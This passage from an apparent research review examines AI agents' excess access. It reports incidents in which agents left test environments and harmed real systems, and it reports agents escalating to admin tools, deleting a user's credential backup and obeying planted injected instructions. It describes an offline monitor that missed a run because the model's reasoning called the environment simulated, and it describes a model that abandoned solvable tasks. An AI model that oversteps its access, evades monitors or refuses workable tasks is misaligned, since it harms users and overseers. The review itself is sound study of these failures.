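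The original runs had no monitor that could have stopped them. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The filters it ships with its public models would have blocked all three, but they were triggered by the instructions, before the agent had done anything, because the task was to hack. Testers leave these filters off in such exercises for that reason. A newer monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment caught the behaviour reliably, but this was expected because Anthropic built it in response to these incidents.

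Another filter, which checks each action Claude's coding agent takes, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic thinks the internal model's run may have looked too much like a normal exercise, which the filter had instructions to allow.

One offline monitor, which reads transcripts after a run has ended, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the actions, apparently because the model's written reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. The monitor caught Opus 4.7. It also caught the internal model, but probably only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused.

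This matters for the searches as well as for future monitoring. In the large scan, Claude read transcripts that might contain the same kind of persuasive reasoning. The scan did find the Mythos 5 run again, so the reasoning did not prevent detection in that case. AISI's alarm avoided the problem because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, and network traffic is the same whether or not an agent believes it is in a simulation. Monitoring has other limits when misuse is very rare, but a connection that should not exist is comparatively easy to find in a network log.

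### A revised reading

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. It said the models had been misinformed and were arguably reasonable to mistake real systems for part of the test. By the end of August, the company also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

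In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result from the incident in isolation, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way in its reasoning. Anthropic now calls the incidents serious but maintains that the models pursued only their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they did.

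Both readings can be partly right. Either a sealed network or a model that stopped when it reached a stranger's system would have prevented all of the incidents. The mistake in the July reading was to treat the discovery of unknown access as a sufficient explanation of what the agents did with it. AISI's agents had internet access that everyone knew about, and no one had told them they lacked it, yet Mythos 5 still acted against real people.

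Almost everything public about the four incidents, including the counts, comes from Anthropic. The company has signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement's first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published findings from this investigation by early December 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns the OpenAI incident. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's August risk report. With transcripts from the whole period, METR may be able to establish how many runs were connected to the internet.

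## How is unused access measured, and how much of it is there?

To measure unused access, an evaluator takes everything an agent could have done and subtracts what it did, or what it needed to do. The result depends heavily on how the evaluator defines each of these. Companies and researchers have reported that office workers leave 96% of their permissions unused, that cloud accounts leave 99% of theirs unused, that 99.8% of automated GitHub workflows have too much access, and that about 10% of add-ons for AI agents do more than the user's task requires. Each figure comes from a different subtraction, so they measure different things. Only the last concerns AI agents.

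### Counting excess at each step

The most exact definitions come from CreepScope, the method Yu and colleagues built to track an agent's access through a task. In their model, a permission combines a tool, an operation, a resource and a scope. An example would be permission for a mail tool to send messages from one mailbox to colleagues only. At each step t of a task, the granted, reachable and exercised permissions form the sets Gₜ, Aₜ and Xₜ, where Aₜ is what the agent can reach just before its next call. Two more sets describe what the task needs:

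- **Required now (Pₜ):** the smallest set that the current step needs.
- **Required from now on (Fₜ):** everything that the current step and all later steps need.

If Hₜ stands for everything that earlier steps needed, the main measures are:

- **Capability-step exposure** = Σ |Aₜ ∖ Pₜ|. This is the total of surplus permissions from the earlier comparison of policies.
- **Stale-after-use exposure** = Σ |(Aₜ ∖ Fₜ) ∩ Hₜ|. Count only the permissions that an earlier step needed and no remaining step does.
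- **Residual privilege debt** = |A| after the last step. Count whatever the agent can still reach when the task is over.

These formulas include neither the granted set nor the exercised set. Yu and colleagues count a permission as "used" once the task has called for it, even if the agent never exercised it. CreepScope therefore measures access that the agent does not need. Auditors of companies' permissions usually count access that nobody exercised, which they can find from logs without knowing what anyone's job required.

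The table compares the measures using the earlier three-step task, in which the agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message. Each step needs one permission, and the cells list the extra permissions.

| Step | All permissions from the start | Added when needed, then kept | Lent for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Change, send (2) | None (0) | None (0) |
| 2. Change | Read, send (2) | Read (1) | None (0) |
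| 3. Send | Read, change (2) | Read, change (2) | None (0) |
| **Capability-step exposure** | **6** | **3** | **0** |
| **Stale-after-use exposure** | **3** | **3** | **0** |
| **Residual privilege debt** | **3** | **3** | **0** |

At step 2, an agent with all three permissions has two that it does not need. Permission to read is stale because the task has finished reading, and permission to send is early because the task will need it at step 3. Over the whole task, 3 of the 6 units are early and 3 are stale. Granting each permission only when the agent needs it removes the early units but leaves the stale ones, which disappear only if permissions expire.

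The averages from the replay of 12 workflows break down the same way. For an agent with every permission in the domain, the total of about 117 units of access consists of about 91 that the task never needed, 13 early and 13 stale. An agent limited to the task's own permissions from the start avoids the 91, and one that gains those permissions as it goes also avoids the 13 early units. At the end of a workflow, the agent with full access could still use about 22 permissions on average, and the other two agents could use 5.5.

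The recurring 13 follows from the lengths of the tasks in the replay. If a task has n steps and each needs a different permission, an agent that keeps them all accumulates 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) stale units, or n(n − 1)/2. The replay's tasks have four to seven steps, which gives 6, 10, 15 and 21 units, an average of 13. The replay is therefore a check that the accounting works. The formula also implies that stale access grows roughly with the square of a task's length, so a 40-step task of this kind would accumulate 780 units. Real agents reuse permissions, which would slow the growth.

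The figure of 91 is more arbitrary, because Yu and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves, decided what each step needed and chose which permissions "full access" would include. A longer list would have raised the figure. Their software also checks only the name of a permission, so messaging a colleague and messaging a stranger count as the same thing. None of the workflows includes a retry, a branch or a permission that the agent needs twice.

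The policy that scored zero depends on knowing exactly what each step will need. Yu and colleagues call this result an upper bound on what expiring permissions could achieve, since no real system has that knowledge. They also acknowledge that the replay demonstrates how to measure excess access but doesn't show how common it is.

All the main measures count a permission to read a public page the same as a permission to delete a database. Yu and colleagues offer a version that multiplies each permission by a risk weight and by how long the agent has it. They chose the weights themselves, before looking at the results, and do not present them as estimates of harm. The weights changed the size of the totals but not how the policies ranked.

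### Finding everything an agent can reach

All of these formulas depend on the reachable set, Aₜ, which an auditor of a real system has to reconstruct. This is hard because every helper agent, cached login or tool with its own credentials can give the agent further access. For example, a helper agent may have a shell that can read a saved token, and the token may give access to a service that isn't listed in the original agent's configuration.

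No one can fully automate this search. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer system's permissions as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is an object such as a file, and each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. One command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it. In the paper's example, Sam creates a file called Data, which adds a column to the table, and then gives Joe permission to read it, which puts "read" in Joe's cell in that column.

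Harrison and colleagues asked whether any sequence of commands could leak a particular right, meaning give it to someone who did not already have it. They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system. To do so, they built a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, inside the permission table. Rows and columns represent the machine's memory, commands represent its moves, and a certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches a certain state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any program would reach a given state, which Alan Turing's work in the 1930s had shown to be impossible.

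Despite this result, Harrison and colleagues stress that an auditor may still be able to settle the question for a particular system or class of systems. They give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they concede that such systems are unrealistic. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in the same year for which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size.

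The difficulty comes from systems that can keep creating new users and objects. If a system could not create them, it would have only finitely many possible tables, and a program could in principle check them all. Agents that start sub-agents, write files and generate credentials are creating new users and objects, so an auditor cannot assume that their permissions are one of the easy cases.

### Auditing real coding agents

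Auditors can make the problem manageable by checking a fixed list of outcomes. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) compiled 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace or reading a credentials file. They then checked which were possible in 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode.

For each outcome, Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest groups of participants who could bring it about together. The participants were the main assistant, the human user, any second model that reviews the assistant's actions, and any helper agents. For example, the smallest group has one member if the assistant can delete a file by itself, and two if the deletion also needs the user's approval. Chen and colleagues read the agents' source code and ran experiments in simulated environments with made-up data and credentials.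 One working route was enough to show that an outcome was reachable, but to show that it was unreachable, they had to argue that every route was closed.

The table leaves out the four Gemini configurations that add a reviewing model.

| Configuration | Outcomes reachable, out of 599 | Outcomes the assistant can reach alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks the user for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, asks a reviewing model | 597 | 318 |
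| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 |

The names of the settings are a poor guide to these numbers. Switching Codex to full access lets the system reach only two more outcomes, but it removes the need for approval from 279 others. OpenCode's Plan setting blocks the main agent from editing files in the ordinary way, but the agent can still run shell commands and delegate to helpers, so it can reach the same 537 outcomes as in the Build setting. Gemini's Plan setting removes the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. An auditor who compared only the lists of permitted tools would see a restriction in both Plan settings and could easily miss how much more Gemini's restricts.

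Delegation added a lot of access that a list of tools would not show. OpenCode's Explore, a helper for searching code, can bring about all 537 outcomes on its own. Helpers that Codex starts get the same permissions as the main assistant. Chen and colleagues distinguish delegation from adding a reviewer whose agreement is required. When they turned on Gemini's reviewing model in the three settings with a shell, the number of outcomes the assistant could reach alone fell to 11, while the total stayed at 552.

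Chen and colleagues may have missed some routes, so their counts of reachable outcomes are lower bounds. For the same reason, an outcome that seems to need two participants may need only one. They found ways around some approval checks in Codex and OpenCode, and reported them privately to both developers in September 2026. The counts apply only to the versions they examined and to their list of outcomes, which are all weighted equally. Chen and colleagues also treat an approval as a real check even if the user approves nearly everything.

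AuthorityLens measures what agents can reach but not how much of that access they use. The best-known figures on use come from studies of people and ordinary software.

### The 96% figure

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions in business applications, or about 1,500 each. Oso, which sells access control software, produced the research with Cyera, a data security company. They found that workers left 96% of these permissions unused over 90 days. Workers also opened only 9% of the sensitive data they could reach, and 31% of workers could change or delete such data.

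Much of the 96% comes from workers who did nothing. Oso reports that in most applications, only 4 in 100 workers took any action during the 90 days. The active workers left 83% of their permissions unused. So if an agent took over an active worker's account and behaved exactly as the worker had, 83% would be a better estimate of its unused access than 96%.

These figures are hard to combine. If 4% of workers were active and used 17% of their permissions, and all workers had the same number of permissions, total use would be about 0.7%. For total use to be 4%, the active workers would have to hold about 24% of all permissions. That is possible, because active workers may well have more responsibility, but the figures may also have different denominators.

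The percentage also depends on what counts as one permission. Oso counts each combination of an action and a type of resource, so a worker who can read 500 sales records and reads only one has used 100% of that permission. By a similar count, the coding assistant that used 2 of its 40 or so GitHub tools used about 5% of its access. Under the earlier count of about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, the figure would be about 0.1%. Neither count is wrong, but comparing percentages between them would be meaningless.

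Oso acknowledges that its data comes from companies that already pay for tools to manage access, so it may not represent companies in general. Oso also argues that agents will inherit people's unused permissions and use them at machine speed. It cites research by the security company CyberArk that makes the inheritance plausible, in which 45% of enterprises applied the same privileged-access controls to agents as to people. But Oso did not observe what agents do with inherited permissions. It compares a human team that opens 9% of records with an agent that opens 100%, but labels this comparison an illustration.

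### Older figures for cloud accounts and GitHub workflows

Parkinson and colleagues cite two earlier figures as evidence that organisations rarely achieve least privilege: accounts in a multi-cloud study used 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of GitHub workflows had too much access. They quote both accurately, but the original publications show that the two figures measure very different things.

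The 1% figure appears in a blog post by Microsoft (2023) summarising its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023). The report draws on more than 500 risk assessments and promotes a Microsoft product for managing permissions. It covers "identities" on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. An identity can be a person, but programs, virtual machines and scripts outnumbered people by ten to one. Over 60% of identities had used no permissions in the previous 90 days. If inactive identities had as many permissions on average as active ones, the active ones would have used about 2.5% of theirs.

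More than half of the identities were "super admins", which have every permission on every resource. The platforms offered over 40,000 permissions in total, so a super admin that used 400 different ones would have used only about 1%. The percentage would also fall whenever a cloud provider launched a service with new permissions, even if nobody changed how they worked. A low percentage here is good evidence that organisations give out administrator rights too freely, but weaker evidence about how much access a carefully configured program leaves unused.

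Microsoft's figures from other years are similarly low. Its *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* found that 2% of permissions were used, based on 209 million identities that Microsoft's product discovered in 2023. The apparent rise from 1% to 2% does not show that organisations improved, because the samples differed and the figures are rounded.

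The GitHub figure comes from an academic paper, *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in a repository, for example to test newly submitted code. At the time, GitHub gave workflows permission to write to the repository by default. A developer could change this by adding a "permissions" field to the workflow's file, but only about 900 workflows, or 0.2%, had one. The study counts the other 99.8% as over-privileged.

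The figure therefore shows how many developers left a default setting alone. Koishybayev and colleagues did not compare each workflow's access with what its job required. They argue that systems for building and testing code should generally not be able to change that code, which is reasonable for most such jobs. But their method of finding repositories picked up those whose workflows updated the repository or interacted with GitHub's programming interfaces, and they describe changes to the repository as an expected side effect in their sample. Some of these workflows presumably needed at least part of their write access.

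The study is still useful for understanding agents because it found that when a system grants broad access by default, almost nobody restricts it. Even among the 900 workflows whose developers had set permissions, only 62% were read-only.

### Agent skills that do too much

Of the large audits, *SkillScope* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to AI agents. It covers *skills*, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that users install to teach an agent to do a certain kind of job. Wu, Nan and colleagues collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and removed duplicates and unavailable packages, leaving 68,312. They judged 6,590 of these, or 9.6%, to be over-privileged.

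One of their examples is a skill called "deep-work", which is presented as a way to track a user's work sessions on the user's own computer. If the user asks for a graph of the past week, the task requires only reading the skill's records and drawing the graph. The skill's instructions also direct the agent to collect details about the computer, its network settings and traces of past commands, and to send them with the report to an outside Telegram account.

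To find such actions, SkillScope maps the skill's instructions and code as a network of actions and has a language model pick out any that do not fit the skill's stated purpose. It then writes realistic user requests that should lead the agent to those actions. The agent carries out each request twice, once with the suspicious action and once without it. SkillScope labels the action over-privileged if the request did not authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it. It considers only consequential actions, such as reading sensitive data, sending data elsewhere, running commands or making lasting changes.

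Wu and colleagues first tested SkillScope on 200 hand-labelled skills. It found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 harmless ones. If both rates held across all 68,312 skills, the true share of over-privileged skills would be about 4%. Most of the 6,590 skills it flagged would then be false alarms, because harmless skills far outnumber over-privileged ones.

Wu and colleagues later examined 300 of the flagged skills by hand and, after adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, estimated that about 94% of the flagged skills were truly over-privileged. This would raise the share to about 9%, before counting any that SkillScope missed. The two checks are hard to reconcile. The 100 harmless skills in the earlier check may have been unusually difficult to judge, because the researchers had chosen the test set to cover many types of skill and operation. All 300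 skills in the later check had already been flagged, which may have inclined the reviewers to agree. The later check is more directly relevant to the 6,590, but a share between 4% and 10% seems possible.

Written instructions caused the excess in 5,541 skills, and code caused it in 1,498. Both were responsible in 449 skills. A scan of scripts alone would therefore have missed most of the cases.

Oso measures the access people have but did not exercise, while SkillScope measures what an agent did beyond what the task needed. A skill that can access every file on a computer but opens only the right one would pass SkillScope's test, though a measure like Oso's would count nearly all of its access as unused. The 9.6% describes the skills on offer, some of which may have very few users. It does not show how often agents use excess access in ordinary work, which also depends on the tools they choose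 for themselves.

None of these audits measures the access that working AI agents have but do not use. The amount is probably large, since many organisations give agents the same accounts and controls as people, but there is no good basis for estimating a percentage. An operator can estimate the amount for a single agent by comparing the access it can reach with its logs over a representative set of tasks.

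### Unused access may still be necessary

Even an accurate measurement of unused access does not show how much of it an operator can safely remove. If an accountant needs a permission once a year to close the books, about three out of four 90-day windows would show it as unused. Permission to restore a backup may go unused for years and still be essential when a database fails.

Microsoft partly allows for this. It recommends basing permissions on past activity and granting more on demand, so a person who loses a rarely used permission can get it back. This works better for a yearly task than for an emergency, when the person who approves requests may be unavailable.

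Measuring unused access over a task avoids the problem of measuring it over a calendar period, but the evaluator then has to know what the task requires. An agent asked to fix a failing build may need to change only the code, or it may find that the fault is in a configuration file and have to change that too. If it finds the fault in the code, its permission to edit the configuration file will look unnecessary afterwards, although nobody could have known that at the start. Yu and colleagues' workflows avoid this difficulty because every step is fixed in advance.

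Access that is used can also be unnecessary. The deep-work skill used its access to the computer's network settings every time it sent those settings to Telegram, so an audit that looked only for unused permissions would have recommended keeping that access.

### More than one smallest set of permissions

The formulas for excess access also assume that each step has a single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026) tested this assumption in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, using tables published by Microsoft and Google showing which permissions allow which operations. The Microsoft tables cover Graph, the interface programs use to reach data in Microsoft's services, and the Google tables cover 517 programming interfaces.

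Xu compares sets of permissions by the operations they allow. One set is smaller than another only if the other allows all the same operations and at least one more. A set is minimal for a task if it is sufficient and no smaller set is. Two sets can both be minimal when each allows an operation that the other does not.

Reading the basic details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, is one such task. One permission that covers it allows 286 operations across 10 services, including writing to BigQuery. Another allows 565 operations across 27 services, but Google designed it to be read-only. An operator might prefer the read-only permission to protect data from damage, or the first to limit leaks, since it reaches fewer services. Neither permission includes all the operations the other allows, so the principle of least privilege is not enough to choose between them.

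Such cases are common on Microsoft Graph. Xu found more than one minimal set for 29.8% of 493 tasks in which a program acts for a user with a work account, 33.3% of only 24 tasks in which it acts for a user with a personal account, and 30.7% of 450 tasks in which it acts on its own behalf. On Google, the share was 3.2% of 2,822 tasks. Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so these percentages do not measure how often a working agent would encounter the problem.

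Risk ratings do not reliably settle which minimal set of permissions to choose. Microsoft rates the risk of almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4, but for programs acting under work accounts or on their own behalf, the two sets tied in 67% to 74% of the pairs of competing minimal sets. For one task, a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which a program can request an operation) and another that reaches 11 are both rated 4. Xu also compared the sets by the number of operations, write operations and services they cover, and by the extent of their administrative powers. At least two of these measures ranked the sets in opposite orders for 28.7% of the Google pairs and 16% to 23% of the Microsoft pairs.

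An evaluator can therefore get different totals for the same agent on the same task, depending on which minimal set is the baseline. If an agent has both BigQuery permissions but only needs to read the project's details, the evaluator could count either permission as required and the other as surplus. A report of excess access should name the baseline and, as Xu recommends for whoever approves an agent's permissions, show the alternatives.

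## How often do agents use more access than their task needs?

In tests, agents rarely begin a task with a more powerful tool than they need, but many switch to one after a weaker tool fails or when the request is loosely worded. Published rates range from under 1% to over 90%, mainly because researchers tested agents in very different situations.

Ordinary logs are a poor source for these rates because a reviewer who sees an agent use a powerful tool usually can't tell whether a weaker one would have worked. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark built to remove that doubt. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any one of which can complete the task alone. Three work through the normal route, and the other three have broader access or skip a safeguard. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to enrol a student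 in a biology course. The agent can submit the enrolment through the advising system or use an administrator's tool that ignores the enrolment rules. Since both would work, an agent that picks the administrator's tool does so by preference.

The benchmark has 544 scenarios in eight domains, including databases, healthcare and education. Two language models checked that every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tools had more privilege. This avoids the problem Xu found with real permissions, where two sufficient sets may each allow something the other does not.

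The tools are simulated. The first call to each weaker tool returns a temporary error, such as a notice that the service is down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. The stronger tools always work. Yang and colleagues counted an agent as over-privileged if, within five turns, it used a stronger tool while a weaker tool remained untried.

By this measure, 6 of the 11 models over-reached in more than 30% of scenarios. The two highest rates were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both old models small enough to run on a laptop. Qwen3.5-397B, DeepSeek-v3.2, MiniMax-M2.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which are larger, also exceeded 30%. GPT-5.2 over-reached in 9.7% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2.6%. Most models bypassed safeguards more often than they acted on more people or records than the user had asked about. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rates were 45.7% and 13.1% respectively.

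### After a tool fails

Because every weaker tool fails at first, these rates mostly describe what agents do just after an error. GPT-5.2 over-reached in 53 scenarios. It chose a stronger tool immediately in 5, after one weaker tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and separated these cases in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). Three of the four researchers also wrote the earlier proposal to lend agents authority for short periods. The table gives percentages of scenarios under the ordinary prompt.

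| Model | Stronger tool first | Stronger tool before trying every weaker one | Stronger tool at any point | Finished with weaker tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1 | 56.6 | 70.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.9 | 63.4 | 87.7 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.0 | 18.6 | 62.9 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3 | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
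| GPT-5.2 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 50.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 11.9 |

When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in only 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. They ran this control only on the three small models at the top of the table. For the other five, the agent's first choice of tool is a reasonable substitute, since it comes before any errors occur. Those five began with a stronger tool in 0.2% to 3.3% of scenarios.

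The benchmark's own measure, in the third column, misses a lot of escalation because it ignores anything an agent does after trying each weaker tool once. Kimi K2.5 scores 18.0% on that measure but used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. All of this escalation was avoidable, since every weaker tool would have worked on a second call. Retrying or asking the user would have been safer, because the errors described temporary faults and some of the stronger tools wrote directly to a database or skipped an approval. However, an agent that has seen three errors in a row might reasonably conclude that the weaker tools were unavailable.

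An agent can also have a low rate of over-reach because it gives up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of scenarios by any means. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately not used the stronger tools. This would have protected its user from over-reach but left them to do the task themselves.

Llama-3.1-8B over-reached in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun. In the rerun, it often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist, which ended the run. Parkinson and colleagues note that the two studies differed in tool order and in how they ran the models. Because the rates differ so much on identical scenarios, each is best read as describing the model together with the software around it.

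### Labels, instructions and training

Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether agents choose better when they can see how powerful each tool is. They added a note to every tool's description giving the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. For Qwen3.5-397B, the note halved early escalation, from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the share of scenarios where the model used a stronger tool at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%, so the note mostly delayed escalation.

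Instructing agents to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same privilege level helped more, and combining the two worked best for most models. With both, Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool in 39.3% of scenarios and completed 51.1% of scenarios without one, up from 18.8%.

As a control, the researchers replaced the privilege notes with irrelevant ones about response times. DeepSeek-v3.2's early escalation rose from 18.6% to 30.7%, partly because DeepSeek had often ended a scenario without calling any tool and did so less with the irrelevant notes.

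Yang and colleagues tried to change the models themselves. They trained three small Qwen3 models, first on 1,994 worked examples of choosing between tools and then with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each attempt. The base score was 1 for finishing with weaker tools alone, 0.3 for trying all the weaker tools without success, and −1 for escalating early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the two 4B models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool use stayed within about 4% of their previous values.

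The training scenarios were new but had the same design as the test, including errors that disappear on the second call, so the models may partly have learned how this kind of test works. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a model for least privilege in a different environment and then ran it on ToolPrivBench. Under the default prompt, training barely changed how often the model over-reached (45.2% of scenarios before, 45.0% after). When the prompt also explained privilege, the trained model over-reached in 37.9% of scenarios and the untrained one in 41.2%, which suggests that some of the training carried over.

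An agent that ordinary safety training has taught to refuse harmful requests may still use more access than a task needs, such as an administrator's tool to fix a timestamp. When Yang and colleagues applied one such training method, AgentAlign, to Qwen2.5-7B, the model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-reach rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

### Loosely worded requests

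*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on requests about email, online shopping and files. In one task, the model picked one of 20 skills. In the other, it received a skill and picked tools from a list of 56 to 62. The paper ranked the skills and tools in five levels of privilege but did not show the models the ranking or tell them to prefer lower levels. The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the skill choices and 45.2% to 66.6% of the tool choices.

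The figures for tools probably overstate the use of higher access. Li and colleagues count any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privileged, even if it is no more powerful than the tools in the set, so an unnecessary read-only lookup counts. They also count empty or unreadable answers as failures, and these made up a third of GPT-5.4's failures on tools. The figures for skills are more reliable because an over-privileged skill has to rank higher than the one the task needs.

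Even for skills, failure rates depended heavily on how the request was worded. Models failed on 3.3% to 16.7% of plainly worded requests, but on 75.3% to 87.3% of requests that hinted at a broader job than the user needed. Some of these failures may be fair readings of what the user wrote. The published rates imply that only 120 of the 600 requests were plain. Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 35.5% overall, but it would have failed on about 23% if half the requests had been plain and the rest had kept the same mix.

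Coding agents face the same ambiguity when they act. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains two junk files, two project files and a backup of the user's credentials. Three of the four agents tested deleted the backup.

An agent can't limit itself to the access a task needs if it misjudges what access the task needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement with a benchmark called AuthBench. For each of 120 tasks in a computer terminal, a model had to state which files the agent should be able to read, write or run. Frontier models often left out permissions the task required while granting others that were unused or sensitive. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in the kind of mistake it already made.

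Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model first work through the task and list everything it might need, then check each entry and remove what it could not justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and made attacks less successful for every model tested. AuthBench therefore measures an ability, unlike ToolPrivBench, which mostly measures a propensity.

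*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents GrantBox, a benchmark that measures how often agents use their access to carry out an attacker's instructions. The researchers gave agents 122 tools on ten real tool servers for managing cloud systems, databases and personal data, and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents handled. Four older models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3) carried out the attack in 84.8% of cases on average. The rate was 90.6% when the agent chose its actions step by step and 79.1% when it planned the whole task first. Every run included an attack, so these figures are not comparable with ToolPrivBench's.

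### Whether the agent had the occasion

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) covers the most recent models with comparable figures. Lia and Roy Dipta tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated world of nine apps. They instructed the agents to do only what the user explicitly asked. They ran each task in a clean version, in versions with one planted hazard, and in a version with every hazard that fitted the task.

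Despite its name, the "authority" hazard tests whose instructions an agent follows, not whether it uses more access than its task needs. In one example, the user asks the agent to change the password for Venmo, a payment app, but Michael, a real contact of the user, has sent an email suggesting a different password. The agent fails if it sets the password Michael suggested instead of the user's. It needs permission to change the password in either case, so a failure does not show that it used excess access.

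The "boundary" hazard does test whether an agent uses more access than its task needs. In the same task, a friend, Jordan, asks for the new password by text message. The task does not require sending texts, so the agent fails if it tries to send one. A third hazard, "injection", is a planted instruction to do something unrelated to the task.

Lia and Roy Dipta also recorded whether each planted message reached the agent. The table covers runs in which all the hazards were present.

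| Hazard | Runs in which the agent read the message | Failure rate if it did | Failure rate if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 74.2% | 47.6% | 7.1% |
| Boundary | 59.9% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| Injection | 53.4% | 20.4% | 0.2% |

The boundary failure rate is about 17% across all runs. But in about 40% of those runs, the agent never read Jordan's message, so they provide no evidence of how an agent would respond to it. Among the agents that did read it, the rate is 25.3%.

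This can change how models compare. Among runs in which they read the message, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3 235B both failed 28% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 13% and Claude Fable 5.1 35%. Across all runs, Gemini seems about twice as prone to over-reach as Qwen, writing to an app it did not need in 27% of runs compared with Qwen's 14%, but Gemini had read the message in 94% of its runs and Qwen in only 35%.

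Agents that read the message may differ in other ways from those that did not, since more capable models found more of the messages. The versions with a single hazard give a cleaner comparison, because only the message differs. Averaged over the 16 models, agents wrote to an unneeded app in 0.5% of clean runs and 24.5% of runs with the boundary message. The 0.5% is a useful estimate of how often recent models over-reach without prompting, but it covers only changes to an app. The graders did not penalise agents for reading data in apps they didn't need.

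ToolPrivBench measures how often agents use more access than they need after a simulated tool failure, but real services may fail much less often. If 1 task in 50 met such a failure, Qwen3-8B's overall rate of excess access use would be about 9% (0.98 × 8.1% + 0.02 × 56.6%). An operator needs the rate for each situation and an estimate of how often it arises.

### Propensity as a measured quantity

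A rate describes what a model did on a particular set of tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats a propensity as a position on a scale and estimates it from many results, in order to predict how a model will behave on new tasks.

They start from a standard model of ability tests, in which the chance of success rises with the test-taker's ability. More ability never hurts, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Each task therefore has a band of suitable values, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*, and a model whose propensity is *θ* succeeds with probability

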